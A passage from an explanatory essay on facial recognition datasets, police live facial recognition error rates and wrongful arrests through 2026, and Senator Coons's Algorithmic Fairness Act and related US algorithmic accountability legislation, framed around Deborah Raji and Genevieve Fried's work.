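The main historical finding still holds because it doesn't rest on the averages. The largest datasets grew from thousands of images to tens of millions, and documented projects such as Labeled Faces in the Wild show the move to the Web. The researcher Adam Harvey made a similar argument in a talk described in Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*, saying that the switch to neural networks had created an unregulated market for face data. The averages and the total number of people are too unreliable to quote as measures of lost privacy.

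### Documentation, context and a disputed legacy

Raji and Fried first recommend standard documentation for models and datasets. They point to existing templates such as Model Cards, which Raji helped write and which describe a model's intended use and its performance on different groups. Documentation is the easiest of their proposals to carry out and would have prevented some of the confusion they encountered, but it would not solve the problem of missing consent.

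They also want evaluations to consider the setting in which a system is deployed, and they define an audit as an examination of whether the system is fit for its intended use there. A score on stored photographs can't establish this. One of NIST's vendor tests had a second part that judged how easy the product was to use. They propose extending this idea to cover privacy and the ethics of the use. Such an evaluation should help decide whether to release the technology at its present scale, "or at all".

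The paper's most contentious claim is that facial recognition has a "legacy as a military and carceral technology" that anyone improving it must acknowledge. The history strongly supports this. An intelligence agency paid Bledsoe to search mugshots, the Pentagon funded FERET, and the Department of Homeland Security funded NIST's tests. Raji and Fried argue that this history shaped the data, the tasks and how researchers measure success.

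A developer of software that unlocks phones could reply that a technology's origin doesn't determine its present use. Of the most cited datasets in each period of the survey, only FERET came from a government security programme. *Picture of Facial Affect* came from psychology, and Labeled Faces in the Wild and VGGFace came from the Web. The history therefore can't show that every improvement serves the police.

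Raji and Fried have a better argument, based on how companies now sell the technology. A model offered as an online service can end up in almost any product, and the model's developers may not know which ones. A developer who says a model has a harmless purpose should be able to say who else can use it.

The survey reached the general press in 2021, a year after Raji and Fried presented it at a workshop. By then, Fried was advising members of Congress. MIT Technology Review, in *This is how we lost control of our faces*, described the survey as the largest study of facial recognition data so far. Raji told the magazine that researchers had once been extremely careful with face data, but "now we don't care anymore". Amba Kak of AI Now said that progress in deep learning had weakened consent and privacy. Kak had not worked on the survey, but Raji and Fried had both been at AI Now.

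The article also suggested that messier data could help explain the false arrests of two Black men in the Detroit area. The survey didn't test this, and in later cases what police did with a match seems to have mattered at least as much.

### Accuracy and wrongful arrests in 2026

Live facial recognition in London is now far more accurate than in the figures that open *About Face*. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 2,880 alerts between 6 January and 16 October, of which the force confirmed 17 as false, or 0.6%, compared with the 81% reported in 2019. If the fifty or so alerts that the force classed as true without confirming them were all false too, the share would be about 2.3%. The threshold was the same throughout, so a change of setting did not make the later months look better.

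These are the force's own records, and they don't show whether the errors fall evenly across racial groups. In an earlier period, when more than three million faces were scanned, eight of the ten false alerts involved black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times. If a fifth were, that would happen about once in 13,000 times.

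Two other London trials show the arithmetic of the worked example. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the system gave one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the pilot led to 173 arrests. At railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Both systems made very few mistakes per face scanned, but the share of alerts that were wrong was below 1% in Croydon and 100% at the stations. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that by the end of the rail trial,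 the police had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without an arrest resulting directly from the technology.

Police forces prefer to publish error rates per face scanned. Western Australia's police scanned 1,380,882 faces in five months and counted nine incorrect alerts, an error rate of 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Civil Liberties Australia disputes that calculation. The force also reported 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each of these came from a separate alert, around 3% of alerts were wrong. That is still a good result, but it is thousands of times the published rate. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the error rate per alert.

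Most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States come from a different use of facial recognition. An investigator submits a still from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database. If the culprit isn't in the database, the top result is an innocent person who looks like the culprit. A more accurate algorithm may find a closer lookalike, unless its similarity threshold is high enough that it returns nobody.

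*More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, published by Yu and Wessler in April 2026, lists fourteen people whom US police wrongly arrested after such errors. One of them, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. At least two more cases have since come to light. In one, a North Carolina man spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't include the number of searches, and it omits anyone who never learned that software had picked them out. In Williams's case, the police did not tell the court about the facial recognition when they applied for a warrant.

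Human checks often failed because they weren't independent of the software. In at least seven cases, police put the person the software had selected into a photo line-up beside people who looked less like the suspect, and a witness chose the lookalike. Right on Crime's *When Technology Gets It Wrong* reports that Robert Dillon of Florida was a "93% match" before a witness picked him from a line-up. A 93% similarity score doesn't mean a 93% chance of guilt, and the witness was judging the same resemblance the software had found. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, found that people's ability to spot false matches depends on the algorithm and its security setting. Police therefore can't assume that a reviewer will correct the software's mistakes.

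Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups in NIST's tests. That helps only where police use those algorithms, and it doesn't make up for skipping the rest of an investigation. New York police arrested Trevis Williams although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

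Courts have begun to require more than a facial recognition match for an arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had arrested him for check fraud, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to Osorio's complaint, the department's own policy already treated a match as only a lead. The detective denies wrongdoing. Detroit has gone further since it settled with Robert Williams, one of the men on the ACLU's list. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law.

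## The Senate placement and the Algorithmic Fairness Act

Fried entered Congress through TechCongress, a non-profit that places people with technical training in congressional offices. Travis Moore, a former congressional staffer, started it in 2015 because, he wrote for New America, he had needed such help himself. In the first months of the pandemic, TechCongress tripled its early-career programme to six Congressional Innovation Scholars. The class included a geneticist, who joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, and a former self-driving car engineer, who joined Republican staff on a House committee.

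The scholars met with several offices before choosing between them. On 30 July 2020, TechCongress' *Where they're serving* announced that Fried would spend ten months with Coons, "supporting on issues of algorithmic accountability and justice". Her profile lists the geopolitics of AI as her main research interest, so the post drew more on her work at AI Now.

A fellowship of this kind has an end date, unlike a permanent staff job. Fellows receive a stipend, and TechCongress' 2026 terms let mid-career fellows stay an extra month, partly to look for their next job. Fellows can do much the same work as staff members. According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, they research policy, brief members, prepare hearings and write legislation.

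### What the bill required

On 8 December 2020, Coons and nine other Democratic senators wrote to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, about software that screens applicants. According to Gibson Dunn's *Fourth Quarter and 2020 Annual Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems* (2021), they asked whether the commission could obtain hiring tools and applicant data for testing, whether it could publish the results, and what further powers and money it would need.

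Nine days later Coons introduced the Algorithmic Fairness Act, his office's main known bill in Fried's area during her placement. His announcement doesn't name her, and no known source credits her with drafting the bill. She may well have worked on it, given her area and the timing, but that is a guess.

Coons argued that "existing civil rights laws may not be capturing these harms". Those laws protect people from discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. Someone who loses a flat because a database confused them with a stranger has suffered a different kind of harm. The bill covered both biased decisions and decisions that were unfair because of incorrect data.

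The bill applied to what Coons called an "algorithmic eligibility determination". Legilist's *Algorithmic Fairness Act of 2020* (2020) describes this as a company's use of machine learning, advanced statistics, AI or similar techniques to decide on access to education, employment, housing, health insurance or other services. The bill probably would not have covered the Arkansas home-care cuts, since a state agency made them.

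Any such definition also has to specify how much a person can contribute before a decision no longer counts as algorithmic, because many employers have someone approve the software's choice. The Hawaii State Legislature's 2025 bill *Relating to Algorithmic Discrimination* uses the same term for decisions based "in whole or in significant part" on an algorithm. There is no evidence that its drafters took the term from Coons.

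According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Sen. Coons introduces legislation to ensure consumers are treated fairly by algorithms* (2020), companies would have had to do three things:

- Keep an audit trail for every determination, with the data and method behind it, how the company created and trained the algorithm, and the final decision.
- Tell people that an algorithm had assessed them, and give them the information it used.
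- Give them an opportunity to correct that information.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would have studied how companies build and use these systems. It would also have had to stop companies from acting on determinations that were unfair under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The bill also included research funding and a programme to reward good examples.

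Section 5 is much older than the bill and uses "unfair" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for that finding.

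### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for an $8,000 loan from an online lender that is not a bank. (The FTC's Section 5 powers don't extend to banks.) A model estimates her chance of default at 14%, and the lender's limit is 10%, so the lender rejects her.

Under the bill, the lender would have to tell her that an algorithm had assessed her and show her the data. She finds two missed payments that belong to someone with the same name and has them removed. The lender runs the model again, the estimate falls to 6%, and she gets her loan. But the office's summary doesn't include a right to a new decision, and without one the correction would do little for her.

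Loan applicants already had some of this protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in their credit reports. The bill would have added the most protection where a company used information outside credit reports.

Suppose that all her data is correct, but the model gives lower scores to anyone who has had several employers in a year, as seasonal workers often have. She has nothing to correct, so her remaining hope is the FTC, whose investigators could use the audit trail. They could rerun 20,000 stored applications without the number of employers and count how many refusals become approvals. They might find 600.

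The FTC would then have to apply the three parts of the test:

| Part of the test | The case against the lender | The lender's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury | 600 people lost a loan or paid more for one elsewhere | Each person's loss was small |
| Not reasonably avoidable | Applicants didn't know that changing jobs counted against them | They could have applied to another lender |
| Not outweighed by benefits | The variable excludes people who would have repaid | It reduces defaults, and so keeps interest rates down for everyone else |

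The lender's first reply is weak because a federal appeals court accepted in 1988 that small losses to many customers can add up to a substantial injury. That case involved Orkin, a pest-control company that raised fees it had promised not to raise. The dispute over benefits is much harder to settle. The lender has a good defence if 25% of the 600 would have defaulted, but if the rate is 5%, the same as for its other customers, using the variable protects nobody. Because the lender refused the 600, its records can't show whether they would have repaid. The FTC would need evidence from other lenders, or a trial in which the company approved some of these applicants and tracked whether they repaid.

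If the FTC won, it could order the lender to stop using the variable. That would help future seasonal workers more than it would help her, because Section 5 gives individuals no right to sue, and in April 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual means of recovering money for consumers. Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025) calls for stronger remedies, including a right to appeal and either private lawsuits or well-funded state enforcement.

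### Is discrimination "unfair"?

The three-part test doesn't mention discrimination, an awkward gap in a bill aimed at biased algorithms. FTC staff wrote in 2021 that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could break the law, as *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) recounts. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has a very similar power to act against unfair practices by financial companies, told its examiners to treat discrimination as unfair. Business groups sued, and in 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the bureau had exceeded its authority.

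The FTC had more success in December 2023 with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had led staff to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. The FTC alleged that false matches were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, but it also cited people whom staff had followed, searched or humiliated. Those harms fit the test much more easily than a difference in approval rates does.

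Coons's bill would have directed the FTC to apply the test, unchanged, to algorithms, so a company could still have argued that unequal results alone don't meet it. This seems to be the bill's most serious weakness, and a sentence defining discrimination as a substantial injury might have fixed it.

Federal rules generally prevent lenders from asking about race when someone applies for a loan other than a mortgage, so even a complete audit trail of the data behind a refusal would not include the applicant's race. Investigators would have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, which works reasonably well across thousands of people but is unreliable for one person.

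### Letting companies assess themselves

The best-known alternative was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced in April 2019, with Representative Yvette Clarke sponsoring a House version. It relied on impact assessments, in which a company would study its own system, including the design and training data, for "impacts on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy, and security", according to Jones Day's *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The company would also have to describe how long it kept personal information and whether people could see, correct or object to the results.

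IAPP's *US lawmakers introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* reports that the bill covered companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or data on at least a million people or devices, as well as data brokers. Coons's summary mentions no such threshold.

In the loan example, an impact assessment might have caught the job-changing variable before the lender refused anyone. The woman would not have needed to complain, or even to suspect that something was wrong. This is an advantage over a system that depends on notices, since few people have time to check a file of data about themselves and most can't tell which entry mattered. But an assessment of the whole model would be unlikely to find two missed payments attached to the wrong person, so she would still need to see her own data to find that error.

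One objection to the bill is that a company has little reason to look hard for faults it would have to pay to fix. The 2019 bill asked companies to consult outside auditors only "if reasonably possible". *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) welcomed the bill as a first step but criticised its lack of transparency requirements for audits. Unless assessments are published, outsiders can't judge how careful they were. Engadget's *Senate bill would make tech companies test algorithms for bias* raised the concern that the law would create uncertainty and unnecessary overhead, and the question of whether a company would still be responsible for bias that its tests had missed.

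The sponsors answer that regulators and consumers don't know where companies use these systems. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 summary* (2023) presents assessments as a targeted way to find out, without a new agency, a licensing regime or broad new liability. Later versions also address the secrecy. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 5511* (2025), the 2025 bill would create a searchable public database of information from the assessments, give the FTC a technology bureau with at least 50 staff, and let state attorneys general sue.

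Companies could also object to Coons's approach because an audit trail for every decision is expensive and requires storing sensitive data about millions of people, which thieves could steal. However, regulated lenders already keep records of applications, generally for 25 months, and a company can't defend refusing someone if it can't reconstruct why it did so. The security risk is harder to dismiss. Limiting how long companies keep the records would reduce it, but would also make old decisions impossible to check.

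The two approaches complement each other because assessments can find patterns that no individual would notice, and individual records let an investigator check whether the assessment was done honestly. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey and others reintroduced in December 2025, combines much of both. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require an evaluation before release, an independent audit where harm is plausible, annual checks, public notices and a way to appeal. It would also ban algorithmic discrimination, according to Government Executive (2025), so it would not depend on the meaning of "unfair".

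### Federal law since the bill

Coons introduced his bill seventeen days before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote. He doesn't appear to have reintroduced it. The 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act also died in committee when that Congress ended, as LegiScan's *US SB1108* (2019) records. In December 2022, about two weeks before the next Congress ended, Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced a bill to clarify how civil rights law applies to algorithmic decisions. It also lapsed without a vote. A bill introduced so late has almost no chance of passing, but it can put a proposal on record for others to use.

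Wyden introduced the current Senate version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act in June 2025 with seven co-sponsors. U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) does not list Coons among them. Clarke introduced the House version in September. It was still in committee on 21 May 2026, and Legisletter noted that no federal law required companies to check algorithmic systems for bias. Either bill will also lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027.

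Under older laws, a lender, employer or landlord who discriminates still can't escape liability by using software. The FTC and the CFPB can both enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But most of these laws are enforced after harm has occurred, and someone has to detect the harm first.

Federal enforcement has also moved away from disparate-impact cases, the kind that matter most for algorithms. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking rule can be illegal if it harms one group more than others without a good enough justification. The doctrine suits cases about software because there is rarely evidence that anyone intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. People can still sue on this basis where a statute allows it, but they have to obtain the company's data and pay for the analysis themselves. An audit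 trail and a notice would have made that easier.

### After the placement

Fried's ten-month placement would have ended around the end of May 2021. The last dated record of her work is from that February, when *MIT Technology Review*'s article on the facial recognition survey described her as an adviser to members of Congress. TechCongress's undated profile still lists her with Coons.

No later post is documented for Fried, and her path is hard to infer from the programme's other fellows, whose careers varied. In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*, Moore mentions one fellow who stayed on as a senior adviser to Wyden, another who became policy director of the Pentagon's AI centre, and others who returned to technology companies.
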